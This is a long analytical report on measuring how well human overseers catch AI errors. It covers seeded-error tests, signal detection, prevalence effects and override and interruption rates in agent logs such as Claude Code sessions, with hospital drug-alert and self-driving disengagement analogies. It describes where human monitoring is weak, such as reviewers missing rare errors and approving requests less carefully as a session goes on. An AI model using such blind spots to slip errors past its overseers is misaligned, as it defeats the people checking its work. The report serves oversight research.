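Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell faulty outputs from correct ones and how readily they reject. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, so the reviewer needs a threshold and rejects everything above it. Two formulas estimate the reviewer's sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

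d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.80) is 0.84 and z(.95) is 1.64. Sensitivity is the number of standard deviations between the average faulty output and the average correct one. The criterion, c, is the position of the reviewer's threshold relative to the midpoint between those two averages. A negative c means the reviewer rejects outputs readily.

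Suppose two of the refund company's reviewers, Dan and Eva, take the same test:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | .80 | .20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Eva | .95 | .50 | 1.64 | −0.82 |

Dan and Eva tell errors apart from correct refunds about equally well, but Eva has a lower threshold for rejecting a refund. Out of 1,000 refunds with 10 errors, Dan would stop 8 errors and block 198 correct refunds, while Eva would stop 9 or 10 errors and block 495 correct refunds. The company could raise Dan's hit rate to Eva's by telling him to reject more refunds, without training him to recognise errors.

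The formulas also show why Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is hard to interpret. Testers rejected 13.6% of the commands. If they also rejected 3% of harmless prompts, roughly the rate among ordinary users, their d′ was 0.78. If they rejected 10%, it was 0.18, and they could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless prompts.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and what each mistake costs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula:

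β = [P(correct) / P(error)] × [(value of a correct acceptance + cost of a false alarm) / (value of a hit + cost of a miss)]

A reviewer should reject an output when its appearance is at least β times as likely for a faulty output as for a correct one. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to c = ln(β)/d′. Suppose paying a wrong refund costs 50 times as much as blocking a correct one, and right decisions have no extra value. If 10% of refunds are wrong, β is 9/50 = 0.18 and Dan's best c is −1.02, at which he stops 97% of errors and blocks 57% of correct refunds. If 1% are wrong, β is 99/50 = 1.98 and his best c is 0.41, at which he stops 67% of errors and blocks 11% of correct refunds. A lower hit rate can therefore be the best response to rarer errors rather than a sign of carelessness.

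### What the formulas assume

The two formulas assume that reviewers combine everything they notice into a single level of suspicion and keep the same threshold throughout the test. They also assume that these levels are normally distributed, with equal spread for faulty and correct outputs.

The assumption of equal spread often fails when a test mixes glaring errors with subtle ones. Suppose the average faulty output is 2 units more suspicious than the average correct one, and suspicion has a standard deviation of 1 among correct outputs and 1.5 among faulty ones. A reviewer with a fairly high threshold might reject 75% of faulty outputs and 16% of correct ones, which gives a d′ of 1.67. If the same reviewer lowers the threshold and rejects 91% and 50%, d′ drops to 1.33, although the reviewer's ability hasn't changed. Researchers can check for unequal spread by asking reviewers how confident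 they are in each decision. Treating each confidence level as a separate threshold gives several pairs of H and F, from which researchers can estimate the two spreads.

Perfect scores cause another problem, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds one half to the number of hits and one to the number of seeded errors, and does the same for false alarms and correct outputs. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 5 errors then has an H of 5.5/6 = .92, while one who catches 20 out of 20 has an H of 20.5/21 = .98. The second reviewer gets a higher d′ even though both were perfect, so reviewers should take tests of equal length if their scores will be compared.

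### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating oversight in general as signal detection. They argue that oversight can reduce risk only if people reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Researchers could then ask whether a feature of the task, the system or the person affects sensitivity or response bias, which is how readily someone reports an error on the same evidence. For example, an explanation might help a recruiter recognise unfair rankings or just make the recruiter object more often.

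Test designers need the right answers to score how well overseers detect inaccurate outputs, and they must also choose a standard of fairness to score detection of unfair ones. Suppose a hiring tool recommends exactly the qualified applicants, who make up 40% of the men and 30% of the women who apply. An overseer who flags the tool as unfair scores a hit if the standard is equal selection rates, but a false alarm if the standard is that equally qualified people should have equal chances. An unfair pattern may also be invisible in any single output, so the overseer may need to judge batches of recommendations.

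*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why it is worth separating sensitivity from criterion. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some got a tool for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Accuracy and sensitivity did not clearly differ between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme. Their criteria were 0.19 to 0.34 lower than those of people without AI. People with the exploration tool had a criterion an estimated 0.09 lower than people without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

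A hit in this study meant finding a theme that was present, so the results don't show that recommendations made people miss more of the AI's errors. Task knowledge predicted sensitivity but not the criterion, and Benk and Miller conclude from this that experts are as susceptible as novices. A direct comparison of how far recommendations shifted each group's criterion would be stronger evidence.

### Physicians and a failing AI

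*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) tested whether physicians cope when an AI starts to fail. The trial's 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's recommendation. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited the recommendations so that 90%, 60%, 50% and 0% were correct in four successive blocks of ten. In the last block, the sound-wave images also came from different recordings than the audio, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

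Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. A random half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the recommendation. The accuracy of these first answers did not decline significantly, which suggests that bad advice caused the drop, rather than harder recordings or fatigue. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said so. These percentages are less reliable than the accuracy scores because the two researchers who coded the free-text answers agreed only moderately at first (kappa between 0.54 and 0.56).

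Schlicker and colleagues expected that giving a judgement first would help people resist bad advice, but it didn't. In the last block, the group that judged first was right 52.08% of the time, compared with 64.58% for the group that saw the recommendation first. The effect of judging first differed significantly between blocks, but the two groups did not differ significantly overall. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 27 percentage points for the recommendation-first group's advantage in the last block. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a large benefit from judging first in this setting, but weak evidence of harm. One possible explanation is that participants doubted themselves more than the AI, since their confidence in their first answers fell even though those answers didn't get worse.

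Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the 58.33% is also the hit rate for the AI's errors. Participants followed the other 42%. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an older, similar result in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule between 33% and 48% of incorrect advice. For the last block, d′ cannot be computed because there were no correct recommendations that participants could wrongly reject. The first block had only one wrong recommendation, so each participant's hit rate was either 0% or 100%.

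Participants rejected many individual errors without noticing that the system as a whole was failing. Catching individual errors and recognizing a failing system are different abilities, so a test of oversight should score them separately. To score the second, it could record whether overseers report a malfunction and after how many errors.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI alone but worse than people without it. Which result counts as failure depends on whether the hospital would otherwise use the AI alone or no AI.

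The trial also differs from clinical work. The AI failed quickly and always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. Half of its recommendations were wrong, far more than a hospital would normally tolerate. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) concludes from the trial that executives who claim that human oversight protects them should seed known errors and measure how often reviewers catch them. This is good advice, provided that they also count false alarms and deal with the problems below.

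### Seeded errors that are too easy

Test designers can raise the hit rate by choosing obvious errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) placed 357 errors of several severity levels in astrophysics and machine-learning papers. Almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones, and the same is likely true of people.

If seeded errors differ in difficulty from real ones, the remedy is to grade them by difficulty, report a hit rate for each grade, and weight the hit rates by how often each grade occurs in real work. For example, an operator might catch 90% of blatant errors and 40% of subtle ones. In a test where 80% of errors are blatant, the operator's hit rate is 80%. If only 30% of the agent's real errors are blatant, the expected hit rate at work is 55%.

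A company can learn what real errors look like by collecting past ones. Its records will contain mostly errors that somebody noticed, so they will be easier to detect than average. Experts should therefore also examine a random sample of accepted outputs in depth, looking for missing information as well as wrong information. In Litvak's benchmark, seven of the 100 errors went undetected by every system, and all seven were omissions. A designer who creates test errors only by altering amounts and names would not test for omissions.

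Seeding can also leave traces. Airports have this problem with threat image projection, which inserts X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that the resulting images sometimes look unrealistic, and had screeners rate a representative sample for visual artefacts. In a refund test, an altered amount might no longer match the total on the next line. Operators could then find seeded errors by looking for mismatches that the agent never produces.

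The company can check for such traces by giving a separate panel a mixture of seeded and real errors and asking which are which. If the panel does clearly better than chance, the seeded errors need revising. Making harmless edits to some correct outputs also helps, because operators then can't assume that every edited output contains an error.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Real targets can be even rarer. In North American breast screening, there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

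Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the session.

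*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became more reluctant to report a target, with their criteria rising by 1.80 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity showed no clear change. The average rise may be an overestimate, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

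The hit rate from a short test full of errors therefore predicts the hit rate at work poorly, though d′ may carry over better. If Dan's d′ stays at 1.68 but his criterion rises from 0 to 0.8, his hit rate falls from 80% to 52% and his false-alarm rate from 20% to 5%. These studies concern visual search, and checking an agent's refunds or commands may differ. But testers in Anthropic's study blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, which would fit the same pattern, though fatigue could also explain it.

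The most direct remedy is to seed errors about as rarely as real errors occur, as Evans and colleagues did, but this is slow. If an operator handles 200 refunds a day and the company seeds an error in one of every 200, collecting 30 seeded errors takes 30 working days, and the hit rate still has a wide margin of error. A company that can't wait could use a concentrated test to estimate d′, then a smaller number of rare seeded errors to estimate how far the criterion shifts at work.

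#### Seeding changes the work it measures

Adding targets also makes them less rare, which may help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T among shapes like an L. The T appeared in 10% of 250 displays. When the researchers added 50 displays that all had a T and told students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the original displays, with hardly any false alarms.

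In a second experiment, participants searched for either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, participants got better at finding that letter but not the other. If the refund company seeds only wrong recipients, its operators may likewise get better at spotting wrong recipients but not inflated amounts. The hit rate would go up, but it wouldn't measure how well operators catch other errors. The improvement might also fade after the company stops seeding, so a hit rate from a month of tests may not apply to later months.

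Airports avoid the second problem by continuing to insert threat images during ordinary work. Inserting known cases is not necessarily the best safeguard, though. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every trial was associated with a larger shift in the criterion. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on the added displays, and further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback itself. A company could tell operators which seeded errors they caught or missed, without confirming every correct acceptance.

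### When overseers know about the test

Most people work more carefully when they know someone is checking, so an announced test measures the best they can do. A safety team usually needs to know what they do on an ordinary day. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which video recording people during a visual search improved their detection overall, although they still missed more targets when targets were rare. The physicians in the heart-sound trial also knew they were in an experiment, and may have been more careful than they would be on a busy ward.

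Threat image projection is a better model than keeping the whole programme secret, which would be hard and would probably damage trust once staff found out. Screeners know that the system inserts threat images but not which bags will have them. When they spot one, they learn immediately that it was artificial. As Becker and colleagues describe, a screener whose monthly performance falls below a set standard must attend further training.

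The refund company could copy this by telling operators that it seeds errors throughout the year, without revealing when. It would have to intercept every seeded refund that an operator approves, so that no money reaches the wrong person. It should also vary the errors, because operators may warn each other about a particular fake receipt. If operators suddenly catch a much larger share of seeded errors than of real ones, as estimated from the company's audits, they may have learned to recognise the test.

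### Detecting an error without being able to stop it

To score a hit in a test, an overseer may only have to click a button marked "error". At work, the overseer also has to do something about the error, which requires what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

The remedy is to connect the test to the real procedure for stopping the system and to record each step. Suppose operators notice 80% of seeded errors, reject 90% of those they notice, and the rejection arrives before payment in 70% of those cases. They then stop about 50% of the errors (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.70). Reporting only the 80% would hide that a faster stop function might help more than better training. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) likewise suggests studies that assess whether overseers detect problematic outputs, intervene when necessary and accurately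 override bad decisions.

Overseers may also lack the authority to stop something that merely looks odd. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* counts cancelling work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm. The overseer should instead consult whoever has the authority to decide. A test should therefore let overseers refer a case to someone else, and a referred seeded error should count as stopped only if that person acts in time.

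### How overseers reach their decisions

Two operators who each miss four out of ten seeded errors may need different help. One may never look at the recipient's name, while the other looks at it but doesn't realise it's wrong. Evidence on response processes can distinguish these cases.

Eye tracking is the most direct way to see what people looked at. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues divided misses into search errors, where participants never looked at the target, and identification errors, where they looked at it but didn't recognise it. Adding known targets reduced search errors from 17.8% to 12.5% of the displays with a target, but did not clearly change identification errors. Participants looked earlier at items that resembled the added targets but didn't look at more items overall, which would explain why the benefit was limited to targets like the added ones. *Using Eye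 Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people searched less thoroughly when targets were rarer, looking at fewer objects per image.

Review time is easier to collect, and some times have a clear meaning. An operator who approves a three-page refund request in one second can't have read it. Longer times are ambiguous. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people with the exploration tool took 48.5 seconds per decision and people with a plain recommendation took 28.9, but accuracy did not clearly differ. And when Becker and colleagues tracked participants' eyes, hit rates rose from 68.0% to 75.6% without participants spending longer on displays where they found nothing. A company that sets a minimum review time may therefore slow decisions without improving them.

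In a think-aloud study, people say what they are thinking while they work. An operator might say, "The amount looks fine, and the customer has been with us for years," and never mention the forged receipt. The researcher learns what the operator checked and which shortcuts they used. But talking can slow people down or make them more careful, so it's best to use a small group that is separate from the main test.

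Asking for a written reason interferes less. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether an AI assistant helps researchers find 36 errors planted in an AI-written paper, and required reviewers to locate and explain each problem. Evaluators can use such explanations to reject lucky hits. For example, an operator might block a refund that has the wrong recipient, but do so because the customer's message was rude.

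Chen and colleagues did the same with their language models and found that 98% of hits named the requirement that the recommendation violated. When the reviews had no labels showing which restaurant each described, the reason given for about 60% of false alarms was that the evidence could not be matched to a restaurant. Adding the labels eliminated this reason and sharply reduced false alarms, though some models still rejected correct work. A stated reason, whether from a person or a model, may not be the real reason for a decision, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues tested this hypothesis by adding the labels, which gave stronger evidence than the stated reason alone.

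## Counts taken from operating logs

Detection tests can take weeks to prepare and run. An operating log costs almost nothing by comparison, because the product writes it anyway, and it describes people doing their real work. The refund company could compute five counts from its log in an afternoon:

| Count | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Approval share | Actions that wait for a person's approval / all actions |
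| Override rate | Outputs that a person rejects, changes or stops / all outputs |
| Interruption rate | Turns that a person stops midway / all turns |
| Review time | Time between the approval prompt and the click |
| Length of unattended work | Time between the agent's start and its next stop |

A turn is everything the agent does between one message from the user and the next. An operating log might record that someone intervened at 10:42, but it rarely records whether they needed to, and it contains nothing about errors that nobody noticed.

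### What an override rate consists of

Suppose a share p of the AI's outputs are wrong. The overseer rejects a share H of the wrong outputs and a share F of the correct ones (the hit and false-alarm rates of a detection test). Then

override rate = pH + (1 − p)F

The first term counts justified overrides and the second counts mistaken ones. The log shows only their sum, so very different teams can have the same rate. Here are two teams that each handle 10,000 refunds:

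| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (p) | 5% | 1% |
| Errors caught (H) | 80% | 20% |
| Correct outputs overruled (F) | 1% | 4.8% |
| Errors stopped | 400 | 20 |
| Errors let through | 100 | 80 |
| Correct refunds blocked | 95 | 475 |
| Override rate | about 5% | about 5% |

Team A's overrides are mostly right and Team B's are nearly all wrong, but Team B still lets fewer errors through because its agent is better.

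Changes over time are just as ambiguous. As with Ana's score in the operator control index, the rate falls when the agent improves. If only 1% of the agent's outputs were wrong, Team A's rate would drop from about 5% to 1.8%, and a manager could mistake this for complacency. The approval rates published for Claude Code are also hard to interpret. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* gives a rate of 93%, and Anthropic later reported 97%, so rejections fell from 7% to 3%. The agent may have improved, developers may have become less careful, or the two figures may cover different users or kinds of prompt.

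The override rate does set an upper limit on the share of outputs that are both wrong and overridden (pH). If an audit finds that 10% of an agent's outputs were wrong and staff overrode only 3% of all outputs, they caught at most 30% of the errors.

Long review times are even harder to interpret in a log than in a test, because a developer who took four minutes to answer a prompt may have stepped away from the computer.

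### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

Anthropic's February 2026 study used records from Claude Code and from the company's public API, through which customers run their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API it could see only individual tool calls, such as one command or one email, and could not tell which calls belonged to the same session.

In Claude Code, full automatic approval rose with experience, from about 20% of sessions to over 40% among people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns. On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

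The study also measured how long Claude Code worked before stopping. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between late September 2025 and early January 2026, then declined somewhat. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy, because faster models shorten turns and more ambitious tasks lengthen them. Turn length is also a poor measure of inattention, since a user may watch all of a 40-minute run.

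Anthropic interprets the two Claude Code trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rising interruption rate as a sign of "some form of active monitoring" and argues against rules requiring people to approve every action.

#### Other explanations

Anthropic mentions two possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval, so part of the shift may just be people changing a default setting.

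Turning off the prompts can also raise the interruption rate by itself. A new user who dislikes a command rejects it at the prompt, but once she has turned the prompts off, she has to interrupt to stop it. Her interruptions could therefore increase even if she watches the agent less.

Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical prompt from a novice set off about 5 actions and one from an expert about 12. If new users' turns also had 5 actions and experienced users' turns had 12, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn would be 1.0 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions. Counting per action instead of per turn would then show interruptions falling with experience, not rising. This is only an illustration, because the later study rated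 people's expertise at the task, not their experience with the product.

The curves may also compare different kinds of people. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have interrupted more often from the start.

Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, people supplied missing context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Claude assigned these reasons, so the percentages include any labelling errors it made.

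None of this shows that Anthropic's interpretation is wrong. Active monitoring probably explains some of the increase, but the counts can't say how much.

#### Stated limitations

Anthropic describes the API figures as an upper bound on human involvement. When its researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. The figures can also miss human review, because a customer's staff may check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. So 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in those records, and the share of actions that a person eventually checks could be higher or lower.

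The study also covers only one provider, and its Claude Code data mostly concern software, which people can test before they release it. The API sample consists of individual tool calls, so an agent that makes 500 small edits counts for far more than one that sends a single payment. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes several of the riskiest groups of actions were security tests.

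#### Data that would decide between the explanations

Anthropic could start by using its existing records to follow the same users over time, separate their automatically approved sessions from the others and count interruptions per action. If that rate still rose with experience, longer turns and differences between users would become much less plausible explanations.

Those counts would still not show whether people stop the right actions. To find that out, researchers need sessions with known faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 71 cases in which an agent's work contained a silent defect. In one task, participants had to notice that the refund logic was wrong, correct it and verify the new version. The researchers coded 216 messages to the agent and the participants' own test code to see where oversight failed. Participants didn't always deal with a defect, even when they had evidence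 that revealed it. An interruption log would not record most of these steps.

Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, described earlier, covered people who approve prompts. A similar test on experienced users who have switched the prompts off would directly test the claim that they actively monitor. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes two related hypotheses for future work: that people who watch and interrupt read approval requests less closely, and that everyone reads them less closely as a session goes on. If the first is right, people with a high interruption rate will often approve requests carelessly.

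#### What later studies found

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, mostly by correcting its work or reporting a failure after it had finished. Counting only interruptions would suggest that users object about once in 22 turns, rather than every second turn when pushback is included.

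Anthropic's February study reported that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues did not find this pattern in their data, where Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns. Their users are early adopters on public projects, and the two studies may define a question differently, so this doesn't clearly refute Anthropic's finding. But the conflict is a reason not to treat the finding as a general fact about agents.

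Acceptance rates can also mislead, as the SWE-chat data show. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines when it wrote practically all the committed code, compared with 56% when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better output or less scrutiny. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second, which makes better output a less plausible explanation. The tasks differed, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that people checked less.

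These counts also miss much oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers start supervising when they configure the agent and plan the work, and continue when they verify the results.

Changes in product design can quickly change the counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users see fewer approval prompts when they switch from manual to auto mode. Cursor, another programming tool, has also introduced an automatic check. According to Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, some corporate customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The new check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted in about 7% of chats. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't measure how much safety or scrutiny changed.

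### Audits of overridden alerts in hospitals

Drug-ordering software in hospitals raises the same problem. It may warn a physician about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination, and the physician can change the order or override the alert. This software is much simpler than an AI agent, but its override rates are just as hard to interpret, so hospital researchers have asked experts whether each override was justified.

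Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies. Physicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, and reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The clearest example in the review is a study of outpatient care by Nanji and colleagues, in which physicians overrode three kinds of alert at almost the same rate:

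| Reason for the alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |

Physicians wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. A hospital that saw only the override rates would have no reason to treat the two kinds of alert differently.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports an audit of a sample of 300 overrides of alerts about drugs that can damage the kidneys. One researcher extracted the relevant facts from each patient's record, and a physician used written criteria to judge whether the override was appropriate. A third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The reviewers didn't know how often each prescriber overrode alerts, which made it harder for a prescriber's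 reputation to influence their judgments. Two thirds of the sample came from frequent overriders, so the percentage of appropriate overrides needs reweighting to represent all prescribers.

Even an individual's high override rate doesn't prove carelessness. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined eight overrides of drug-interaction alerts from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode them most often. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 appropriate. The other 158 included 34 that put patients at risk of serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

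The results of these audits depend heavily on the criteria reviewers use. Two of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed looked at drug-interaction alerts in intensive care, and both began in 2016. Physicians overrode about 92% of the alerts in one and 87% in the other, but reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in the first and none in the second. The alerts or patients may have differed, but the reviewers may also have applied different standards. Poly and colleagues stress that reviewers within a study agreed closely (kappa from 0.79 to 0.97), but that doesn't make results comparable across studies that use different criteria. Only five of the 23 studies checked whether patients came to harm.

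Most of these audits also looked only at overrides, so they missed physicians who followed a wrong alert and withheld a drug the patient needed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* sampled both overridden and accepted alerts. It found that many physicians changed the order when the alert appeared, then entered the original order again later. The researchers' earlier definition had counted these cases as accepted alerts. The new one counted them as overrides if the same prescription reappeared within 48 hours.

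### Disengagements of self-driving cars in California

From 2014, California required companies that tested self-driving cars on its public roads to report "disengagements". The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined one as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Each company sent the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) an annual report with the road type, the cause and who had initiated each disengagement, along with every car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

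Dividing miles by disengagements gives one number per company, which the press used to rank them. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) put Waymo first with 29,944.69 miles per disengagement and Cruise second with 28,520.34. The DMV had said for years that the disengagement reports were "not intended to compare one company with another".

Suppose two companies' cars each get into danger once every 50,000 miles, and their test drivers always take over in time to prevent a crash. The first company tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt, so they also take over needlessly five times every 50,000 miles. The second company's drivers make only one needless takeover in the same distance. The first company therefore reports 8,333 miles per disengagement and the second reports 25,000. The second company's cars appear three times as safe, although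 they are just as dangerous and its drivers may be taking more risks.

The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told the Detroit News that a worse disengagement figure in self-driving car tests may reflect an operator less willing to wait and see if the car recovers. The 4brad blog post *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* adds that teams varied too much in what they counted as a disengagement. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that, in simulations by Google and Waymo, about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the test driver had not stepped in. The others may have prevented lesser problems or none at all.

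Companies also tested in different places. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports co-founder Kyle Vogt's complaint that the disengagement metric pushed companies towards easier roads, a familiar risk when a count becomes a target. He called it a "myth" that disengagements are a good indicator of readiness for commercial use, and Claims Journal (2020) reports that Waymo rejected the metric too. Both companies had some of the best figures in the state, which makes their objections more credible.

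According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), the reports left out testing in other states, on private roads and in simulation, as well as cars already in commercial service. A company's figure could therefore change when it moved its most mature cars out of the testing programme.

*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. This ratio would fall if drivers took over more often for trivial reasons, so it doesn't make disengagements a good measure of accident risk.

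#### The current rules

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. The rules abolish disengagement reports because, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The DMV also writes there that the old rule covered any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the old text was narrower. Since the regulator's own description doesn't match its definition, it is not surprising that companies applied the definition differently.

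The California DMV now requires monthly reports on four things:

- test drivers taking over because of a system failure, meaning a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably;
- driverless test cars that become immobilised in traffic;
- hard braking, defined as slowing by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more;
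- miles driven in autonomous mode.

These duties began 120 days after the rules took effect, or in late August 2026 if the rules took effect on adoption. Companies must also report crashes and pass on police notices of traffic violations.

Companies have to report system failures regardless of the outcome their simulations predict, which removes one source of discretion. They still have to decide whether it counts as a malfunction when every component works but the car misjudges a cyclist. The braking rule requires much less judgement, because anyone with the sensor data can apply it. Hard braking can still be the right response to a child running into the road, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a safer car.

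### Making log counts interpretable

The most useful addition to a log is an audit of two random samples, one of overridden outputs and one of accepted outputs. Let r be the override rate, j the share of overrides that were justified and m the share of accepted outputs that were wrong. Then

p = rj + (1 − r)m

H = rj / p

F = r(1 − j) / (1 − p)

Suppose Team A's auditors find that 81 of 100 sampled overrides were justified and that 4 of 400 sampled accepted refunds were wrong. With an override rate of 4.95%, the estimates are about 5% for p, 81% for H and 1% for F, close to the true values. The company needs both samples. The sample of accepted refunds alone would barely distinguish the teams, since about 1% of accepted refunds are wrong in Team A and 0.8% in Team B. The override sample shows a much larger difference, with 81% of overrides justified in Team A and only 4% in Team B.

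The estimate of H is still rough. With 4 errors in 400, the true error rate among accepted refunds could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.5%, which puts H between about 63% and 93%. Sampling more of the large or unusual refunds would find more errors for the same effort, but the company would then need to weight the results. Auditors should get the two samples mixed together, without knowing what the operator decided.

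Exposure data show how many opportunities users had to intervene. For an agent, these data include the number of actions, their type and risk, how long they took and whether the user had switched on automatic approval. They also include the model and product versions, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a new default setting for a change in people's behaviour.

Definitions should stay fixed for as long as anyone compares the counts. The refund company would have to decide, for example, whether an operator who rejects a refund and approves it an hour later has overridden the agent. If it keeps the raw events with their times, it can recompute old counts whenever it changes the definition, as the hospital researchers did with re-entered prescriptions.

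Based on the California case, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that anyone planning to compare systems using operating data should first write an "evaluation contract". It states the capability, the outcome, the exposure, the conditions of use, how the data arise and what the comparison is with. For the refund company, it might read: "We compare the share of wrong refunds that operators stop before payment in our Leeds and Cork offices. Both offices use the same version of the agent, we group refunds by size, and auditors check 400 accepted and 100 rejected refunds per office each month." If Cork handles mostly large business refunds and Leeds mostly small ones, the company would realize while writing the contract that it must compare refunds of similar size or not compare the offices at all.

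## Scores given by language models

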